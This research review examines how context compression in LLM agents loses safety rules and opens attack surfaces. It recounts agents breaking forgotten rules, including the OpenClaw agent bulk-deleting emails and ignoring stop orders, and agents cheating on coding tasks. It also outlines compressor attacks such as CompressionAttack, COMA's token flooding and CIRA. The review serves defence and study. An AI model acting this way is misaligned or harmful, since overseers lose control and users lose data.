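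### Rules that vanish from summaries

Compaction leaves text that the model can read normally. It mainly endangers rules that exist only in an agent's history. Chen (2026) tested this risk with simulated office agents in *Governance Decay*. In one task, a rule bans email to anyone outside the company. The agent does some ordinary work, the software summarises the history, and a user then asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Ordinary code checks whether the agent's final command breaks the rule.

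Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Compliance depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. On five of the models, a judge model checked 405 summaries, including some that an attacker had tried to influence. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. An experiment with GLM-5.1 confirmed that the omission caused the violations. The agent never broke the rule when it had a long, uncompressed history. With a summary that omitted the rule, it did so 60% of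 the time, and this fell to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had some models act on summaries that others had written. The table gives the violation rate for company-specific rules, with 15 runs per cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

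GLM had seemed safe because its own summaries were careful. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. An operator who saves money by having another model write the summaries should therefore test the two models together.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as writing only in English or keeping purchases under $100, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points. Models learn in training to avoid destroying data or revealing someone's social security number, so they usually still refuse when the written rule is gone, but general training could not teach them one company's spending limit. A standard refusal test would therefore miss most of the damage from compaction.

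Chen forced the summaries to be short, so 30% is not an estimate for typical products. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. But widely used agent software had the same problem. In 20 runs each, DeepSeek broke the rules 65% of the time with a summarising component built in LangGraph, 95% with one from LangMem, and every time with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages.

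The rule's location made a large difference. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the software always preserves. They rose by 50 points when it was a user's instruction, 45 when it was in stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she had connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by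 Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. It is incomplete, because a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored new ones. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop", but the messages in her screenshot all contained other words. Gizmodo reported that the agent later said it remembered her order and had violated it. That seems to contradict Yue's account, but models' reports of their own earlier behaviour are unreliable, and the conversation may have mentioned the order again by then.

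In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-enacted the incident in August with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. After the history reached 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it. The user then sent a message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

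The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Across all sessions, 75 summaries lacked it. The agent deleted emails in 37% of those 75 sessions, compared with 8% of the sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, though the tasks and models differed. Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, although the re-enactment can't show what happened in her inbox.

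Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional email and spam.

### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different instructions of this kind, which they call side constraints, into long chat, tool-use and research histories. The compactors kept 17% of them on average. LLMLingua-2, the word-deleting compressor, and a method that retained only the last five turns kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the history and the settings.

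Some of this loss may come from the artificial set-up, because the inserted instructions were often unrelated to the surrounding conversation. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports. Marking a constraint as important helped, in one case raising retention from 24% to 38%. Compacting earlier also helped, with retention reaching about 90% for 10,000-token histories of tool use.

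Newer models did better in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In 44 real coding sessions, the models' summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. They dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. *What Compaction Destroys*, another 2026 study, found that Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five.

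The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't cause it. They suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary. The timing of compaction had little effect on task scores for the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, so an operator who tracked only those scores could miss the lost rules.

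These losses and the weakened refusals have a common cause. A compressor keeps what helps it meet its training objective or follow its prompt, and safety rules often help with neither. ICAE's encoder is trained to make a text recoverable, whether or not the main model then refuses the request. A summariser is meant to record what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a record of what it must not do. If a summary omits a requested feature, the agent may find traces of it in its files, but a ban on touching certain files usually leaves no trace there.

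Asking a model to keep the rules when it summarises helps, but does not reliably preserve them. Salle and colleagues' summarising prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at side constraints, which improved retention, but retention stayed below 40% on chat histories.

### Keeping rules out of the compressor

In Chen's solution, called constraint pinning, the software stores each rule separately and puts it back word for word after every compaction, so the rule's survival doesn't depend on the summariser. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% on all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

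Pinning works only if someone can identify the rule and state it explicitly. It also doesn't establish who has the authority to change a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed to be an update from the operator, agents broke pinned rules 17% of the time. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%.

Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model to identify constraints automatically. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any constraint to a list, which the software attaches to every later summary. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of history. On questions with two possible answers, the main model's compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Some agent developers already pin instructions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system that runs teams of agents, places each agent's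 mandate ahead of its summary.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that constraints are lost because a history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. It cites a method that replaces old tool outputs with placeholders and solves as many software problems as summarising does. But whether a constraint is lost depends on whether the compressor is allowed to change or delete it. The placeholder method leaves the user's instructions untouched, while methods that delete the oldest messages were among the worst in both Chen's and Wang and colleagues' tests.

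*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that when agents condensed their stored memories, they kept claims but dropped the limits on using them in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

### Safety-aware cache compression

Operators can also save memory by deleting part of the cache of keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on a system prompt that contained a task and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. When the instruction came before the task, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B generally kept doing the task well as compression increased, but they revealed more and more of the prompt. At extreme compression they revealed less, because too little of the prompt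 was left to repeat.

The methods had deleted the two instructions unequally. One of them, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so an order near the beginning mostly falls into the deleted middle. Placing the order last protected it better, but the models then did the task worse. Chen, Geh and colleagues' remedy, fair eviction, makes the method keep the same share of each instruction:

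*b*₁ / *n*₁ = *b*₂ / *n*₂,

where *n* is an instruction's length in tokens and *b* is the number of tokens kept. This reduced leaks at a small cost to the task, with by far the largest improvement for StreamingLLM. Protecting a few key words of the order by hand also helped.

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, tried to protect refusals in the same way. They first tested Llama 3.1 8B with FastKV, a compressor that passes only a quarter of the tokens to the later layers. FastKV raised the success rate of jailbreaks written with the help of another model from 29.9% to 63.2%. Ni and Lao think the disguise around a harmful request gets most of the attention, so FastKV keeps the disguise and deletes the words that would have triggered a refusal.

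AnchorKV changes how FastKV chooses tokens. Ni and Lao averaged the key vectors of harmful prompts at one layer and subtracted the average for harmless prompts, which gives a direction associated with harm. Each token *t* then gets the score

*a*ₜ − *λ* *ā* *h*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is its importance according to FastKV, *ā* is the average importance, *h*ₜ measures how far its key points in the harmful direction, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The tokens with the highest scores survive. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt from the penalty.

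With *λ* = 10, jailbreak success fell from 68% to 13%. The average score on 16 long-text tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6, compared with 49.2 without compression. With a stronger penalty of *λ* = 300, jailbreaks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than with FastKV alone.

It isn't clear why AnchorKV works. The penalty makes harmful-looking tokens more likely to be deleted, yet Ni and Lao attribute the problem to FastKV deleting too many of them. They also counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, which adds to the uncertainty.

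Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that counting refusals by phrase can be misleading. After they deleted 70% of the cache of a small Qwen model, refusals counted by phrase fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, but a trained classifier detected almost no change (99.0% and 99.5%) because the model was still refusing in different words. A person who read the 56 disputed answers agreed with the classifier on 53. On another set of harmful prompts, the classifier did detect a drop in refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

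Some of the damage that Ni and Lao attribute to FastKV may therefore be refusals in unusual wording, and some of AnchorKV's benefit may be the return of standard refusal phrases. Ni and Lao tested the penalty on one model with one attack program, and they did not adapt the attack to the penalty.

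## Can an attacker target the compressor itself?

Chen's agents lost their rules when a summary accidentally left them out, but an attacker can try to cause such losses on purpose. The model works only from what the compressor passes on, so the compressor is a single point of failure whose mistakes no later step can correct. If an attacker alters a web page so that it compresses to the same form as a page without a key fact, the model will answer as if that fact were missing, however capable it is. Merging different inputs into one short form was meant to protect the model from paraphrase attacks, but here it helps the attacker.

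The compressor is often also smaller and less safety-trained than the model it serves. LLMLingua can score words with GPT-2, a 2019 model, and developers train most compressors to preserve content, not to resist manipulation. Some are fragile even when nobody attacks them. *Lost in Compression*, an audit covering ten languages, found that compressors trained on English disproportionately damaged text in other languages. An attacker can therefore write a hostile web page in the language the compressor handles worst.

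### CompressionAttack

*CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can edit public material that an agent will retrieve, such as a product page or a tool's documentation. The attacker can see the main model's answers but not its weights. Without adding any commands, the attacker alters the text to change which facts survive compression.

In one example, an agent compares two phones. A hard compressor normally reduces the iPhone's description to a few selling points, including its titanium body and A18 Pro chip. When an attacker makes small edits to the description, the compressor keeps little more than "sleek" and "chip", and the agent recommends the Samsung phone instead.

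Liu and colleagues attacked four compressors. Their attack on the hard compressors, Selective Context and LLMLingua, searches for small changes to important words, using a separate language model to estimate how the compressor will score them. Their attack on the soft compressors, ICAE and AutoCompressors, requires the compressor's weights because it uses gradients to push the compressed vectors towards a chosen meaning or away from the original one.

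The tests covered two tasks. In the preference task, the model chose the best of five products or software tools, and the attacker tried to promote one option or demote the model's favourite. In the question-answering task, the attacker altered a background passage, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The ranges in the table cover different versions of the attack, and "best rival" is the most successful of five simpler or older attacks.

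| Compressor | Promote an option | Demote the favourite | Best rival, preferences | Cause a wrong answer | Best rival, questions | Wrong answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | 65–70% | 95–98% | 41% | 73–80% | 24% | 16% |
| LLMLingua | 63–69% | 92–98% | 36% | 55–62% | 19% | 13% |
| ICAE | 35–46% | 96% | 15% | 73–86% | 32% | 16% |
| AutoCompressors | 38–40% | 80–83% | 18% | 89–98% | 51% | 37% |

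The paper's main success rates, 82% for preferences and 87% for questions, are averages that somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The 82% combines promotion with demotion, and an attacker can demote a rival's product only by editing the rival's description. A seller who controls only one page can only promote that page, and promotion worked about two thirds of the time with hard compressors and about 40% of the time with soft ones. The 87% comes from the soft compressors, one of which already caused wrong answers 37% of the time without an attack.

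Some versions of the attack on soft compressors adjust the input vectors directly or add learned blends of word vectors, which someone who can only post text can't do. That attacker would first have to find real words with the same effect, so the rates in the table are probably too high for an attack through a web page.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from compression, because the main comparisons don't include a run in which the model reads the same altered text uncompressed. Some of the edits insert favourable or unfavourable adjectives next to a product's features, which might sway a model even if it read the whole page.

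The hard-compression attack transferred to other main models, though not equally well. On question answering, its most effective version caused wrong answers 84% of the time with Llama 2 7B, 78% with Llama 3 70B and 41% with Qwen3 32B. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger models' better reasoning. Another possibility is that those models remembered some answers, since the passages come from Wikipedia.

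Detection mostly failed. Filters that look for improbable text often caught less than 5% of the altered inputs, although one caught 17% of one kind. GPT-5, asked to judge whether the text looked natural, also caught between 1.5% and 17%. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train the main model to ignore commands in data, caught 10% or less, because the text contained no command and the damage had happened before the model received it. A careful human reader might do better, since the altered phone description contains strings such as "Ax$18 Pro".

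Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on working agents. Five edits to one tool's description made the coding agents Cursor and Cline, running on GPT-5, choose a different tool. This shows that the attack is possible in a realistic agent, but it doesn't establish a success rate. Cursor's software is closed, so the researchers had to connect LLMLingua to it themselves.

Publishers may want to use the same weakness against AI crawlers. *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes page edits that human readers can't see but that make a crawler's compressor lose the page's content. The method needs only a limited number of queries to the target compressor, and it also worked on GitHub Copilot.

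### One budget for trusted and untrusted text

A later version of the CompressionAttack study, retitled *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface*, introduces a new attack called COMA. The attacker no longer needs the target compressor's weights, because COMA develops its edits on substitute compressors and models. Across six compressors and three tasks, COMA succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the best competing attack. The attack, the tasks and the compressors all changed between versions, so the drop from the earlier 82% and 87% doesn't show that compressors became safer.

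The new version also defines the harm more carefully, as adversarial information loss: the damage an attacker causes beyond what compression does anyway. Write *s* for the trusted instructions, *x* for the original untrusted text and *x̃* for the altered version. If *d* measures how far the final answer is from a correct one, the loss is

*d*( *f*(*C*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*)) ) − *d*( *f*(*C*(*s* ⊕ *x*)) ).

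For example, with AutoCompressors in the earlier test, wrong answers rose from 37% to as much as 98%, so the attacker caused at most 61 of those 98 percentage points.

COMA exploits systems that compress trusted and untrusted text under a shared budget. Suppose a company's instructions take up 200 tokens, including a ban on emailing outsiders, and the retrieved web pages take up 1,800. A hard compressor scores all 2,000 tokens and keeps the top 500. An attacker can remove the ban completely by filling the pages with 500 tokens that score higher than the ban's. Those tokens don't have to mean anything, so an injection filter may not block them. Trusted and untrusted text also compete for space in a shared set of memory vectors, but there the instruction would fade or become distorted instead of disappearing word by word.

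Separate budgets for the instructions and the pages would end this competition. If the compressor keeps 50 tokens of the instructions and 450 tokens of the pages, the prompt is just as short, but nothing in the pages can displace the instructions. The compressor also needs to process the two texts separately, because LLMLingua-2 scores each word using the text on both sides of it. In a joint run, a hostile page could still change the scores of the words in the ban. Fair eviction, the cache-compression method described earlier, uses a similar quota to stop one instruction from crowding out another.

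However, separate budgets protect only the trusted text. A separate budget for the instructions would have made no difference in either of CompressionAttack's original tasks, because the attacker altered product descriptions or background passages, which are already untrusted. Giving each page its own budget would stop one seller from crowding out the others, but someone who can edit a page could still make the compressor drop the most important fact on it.

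The developer also has to separate text by who wrote it, and the prompt's layout may not show that. In the tool-selection demonstration, Cursor and Cline placed the descriptions of third-party tools inside the system prompt, so a rule that gave the system prompt a protected budget would have protected the attacker's text too.

### Attacks on compressed images

Researchers have measured more directly how much the compressor contributes to errors in models that take images as input, by running the same altered picture with and without compression. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, turns a picture into 576 visual tokens. Compressors rank these by importance and keep perhaps 32 to 192, or merge similar ones. The attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

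Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* that even random noise did more harm when the model used compression, and the harm grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. When they gave the model the noisy picture but made the compressor use its token ranking from the clean one, accuracy returned almost to normal. The noise had left most of the useful content intact but had changed the ranking, so the compressor discarded the wrong tokens.

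Their attack, CAA, does this deliberately by making unimportant parts of a picture rank above important ones. Without compression, the model can still find the important parts, so it usually answers correctly. On average, CAA reduced relative performance by 47.61 percentage points more with compression than without it. For ordinary attacks, the difference was 2.36 points.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, give a stricter definition. They start with pictures that the model answers correctly both with and without compression, then alter them. A compression-specific failure is a picture that the full model still gets right but the compressed model gets wrong. Their attack, CIRA, lowers the ranking of important tokens while preserving their content. It needs access to the part of the model that encodes images but no knowledge of the compressor or the question.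 They compared it with CAA, with VEAttack, which ignores compression, and with CAGE, which targets tokens likely to survive it:

| Attack | Full model fails | Only the compressed model fails |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | 50.20% | 5.92% |
| CAA | 3.32% | 3.24% |
| CIRA | 6.92% | 20.35% |

CIRA's rate rose from 12.04% when the compressors kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when they kept 32. In a separate experiment on failures of this kind, Li and colleagues swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones, using the correct answer to choose them. This fixed 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps. So for many of these pictures, the encoder had captured the necessary information but the compressor had discarded it.

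CAA's results vary widely between studies. It caused a large gap in its designers' tests but only 3.24% compression-specific failures here. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured 15.7% on a similar scale, and 22.1% for their own attack. Yan's study and Li's share five researchers, so the two are not independent. The studies also used different measures, compressors and limits on pixel changes. A low failure rate under one attack is therefore weak evidence that a compressor is safe.

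### Attacks designed for the wrong model

Compression can also make a system look safer than it is. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, the ICML 2026 paper that introduced the CAGE attack, explains why. An attack developed on the full model spreads its changes over all the visual tokens, so many of the changes are lost when the compressor discards tokens. CAGE instead concentrates its changes on tokens that are likely to survive under a range of budgets, and is designed to make the most distorted tokens rank higher. It reduced accuracy further than the earlier attacks, so tests with those attacks had overstated robustness. Misleading gradients led to similar overestimates for bottleneck classifiers.

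In a text example from CompressionAttack, JudgeDeceiver, an older attack optimised directly against the main model, succeeded 26% of the time on the preference task with Selective Context, hardly more than the 24% with no attack. Edits designed for the compressor promoted an option 65% to 70% of the time. A developer who tested only with JudgeDeceiver might therefore wrongly conclude that the compressor was an excellent defence.

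A fair test therefore needs attacks built for the complete system. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues this for image codecs, whose designs are public, and criticises earlier work for testing a defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. The same argument applies to LLMLingua and other compressors that anyone can download.

Li and colleagues' own defence shows how much this knowledge can matter. It ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of a picture and keeps those with high average rankings, because CIRA's changes to the ranking tend to disappear when the picture is shifted. On one compressor, the defence cut CIRA's rate from 18.22% to 3.39%. A version of the attack that accounted for all four copies raised the rate to 12.70%, about three quarters of its rate with no defence.

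### Does compression amplify small changes?

The attacks described so far alter a picture before compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who alter the picture after compression. Compression discards detail that helped the classifier tell classes apart, so the compressed picture tends to be closer to the point where the classifier changes its answer, and a smaller alteration is then enough to change it.

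They measured this by sampling pictures similar to 100 correctly classified originals. As JPEG compression got stronger, the classifier labelled fewer of these pictures correctly and favoured the right answer by a smaller margin.

How much compression amplifies an attack is less clear. In the study's leading example, a single-step attack left a classifier with 23.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones, but the attacks seem to have differed in strength. At equal strength, accuracy was 22.8% on ordinary pictures and 19.5% on compressed ones under a weaker attack, and 10.0% and 8.5% under a stronger one. On six adversarially trained classifiers, compression lowered accuracy under this attack by a further 7 to 9 points. Part of each gap probably exists because compression lowers accuracy even without an attack.

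When Evans and colleagues instead attacked the picture first and compressed it afterwards, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%, because compression removed some of the attacker's changes. Li and colleagues also cite work in which discarding visual tokens improved robustness.

Someone who sends an email or edits a web page changes the text before it is compressed, so an attack that wasn't designed for the compressor may well become less effective. Amplification is more of a concern if an attacker can change the compressed form itself, for example by tampering with stored gist vectors. However, none of these experiments tested compressed text.

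### Checking what the compressor did

If a hard compressor drops the ban on emailing outsiders, an engineer can spot the omission by reading the compressed prompt and fix it by putting the sentence back. Nobody will read thousands of prompts a day, but a simple program can check each one for required phrases. The compressed text may be ungrammatical, but engineers can still read it to investigate when something goes wrong.

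A gist vector offers no such evidence, because an engineer can't point to the numbers that represent the ban or tell whether a hostile page has changed them. Repair is also harder, because an operator like Shopify has no sentence to put back and has to retrain its vectors instead.

An operator could check the vectors by turning them back into text and comparing the result with the original. This is practical with ICAE, whose training already includes reconstruction. The operator would have to check a fixed company prompt only once per version, but the model would have to write out every incoming document in full, which would use more compute than the compression saved. Gist tokens trained only to reproduce the model's answers may not support reconstruction without a separately trained decoder.

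Even an accurate reconstruction can be misleading. The model fills gaps with likely words, so it might restore a common rule that the vectors barely stored, or turn an unusual exception into a more ordinary one. Reconstruction also tests only whether the content can be recovered, so it would probably have missed the weakened refusals that Nguyen and Lin found.

A more informative test is to check the model's behaviour on requests whose correct handling depends on each rule. A company can write such tests for one standing prompt, but not for every page that an agent might read. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues) proposes a broader framework for evaluating compression methods. The framework can help a developer choose a compressor, but a method that preserves information well on average may still fail on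 a page that someone has altered to defeat it.

### Keeping text out of the compressor's reach

The safest way to protect a rule is to keep it out of the compressor. Chen's constraint pinning does this for an agent's history, and Zhang and Sun base AGORA's quality guarantee on a similar set of protected text. In the earlier example, keeping all 200 tokens of instructions and compressing only the pages gives a prompt of 650 tokens instead of 500. That is about threefold compression instead of fourfold, but no web page can displace the ban. Pinning is less useful for evidence, because it's unclear in advance which sentence of a page will matter, and pinning the whole page saves no tokens.

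Another option is to give the model both the original text and the compressed version, as Li, Ahn and colleagues do in SecurityLingua. Then an attacker who tricks the compressor can't hide anything from the model, but the prompt gets longer instead of shorter.

An operator could instead run the system with and without compression and compare the answers. This would use Li and colleagues' test for compression-specific failures as a monitor. The model in the uncompressed run should have no access to tools, because it reads any hidden instructions in full. Agreement between the two runs doesn't prove the answer is right, since a false statement on a page can mislead both.

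Suppose a compressed run costs a quarter as much as a full one. Comparing the two runs on every request would then cost 1.25 times as much as not compressing. Comparing them on a random tenth of requests would cost only 0.35 times as much as not compressing, but an attack on a single request would escape comparison 90% of the time. It makes more sense to reserve the second run for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files.

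These safeguards are mostly untested against an attacker who knows about them. Dongdong She, a co-author of the CompressionAttack study, now supervises a student project to develop better safeguards. According to the project's description, HKUST's *Defense on the Confused Deputy Attack on context compressor of LLM Agent*, no practical defence yet blocks attacks on context compressors effectively.
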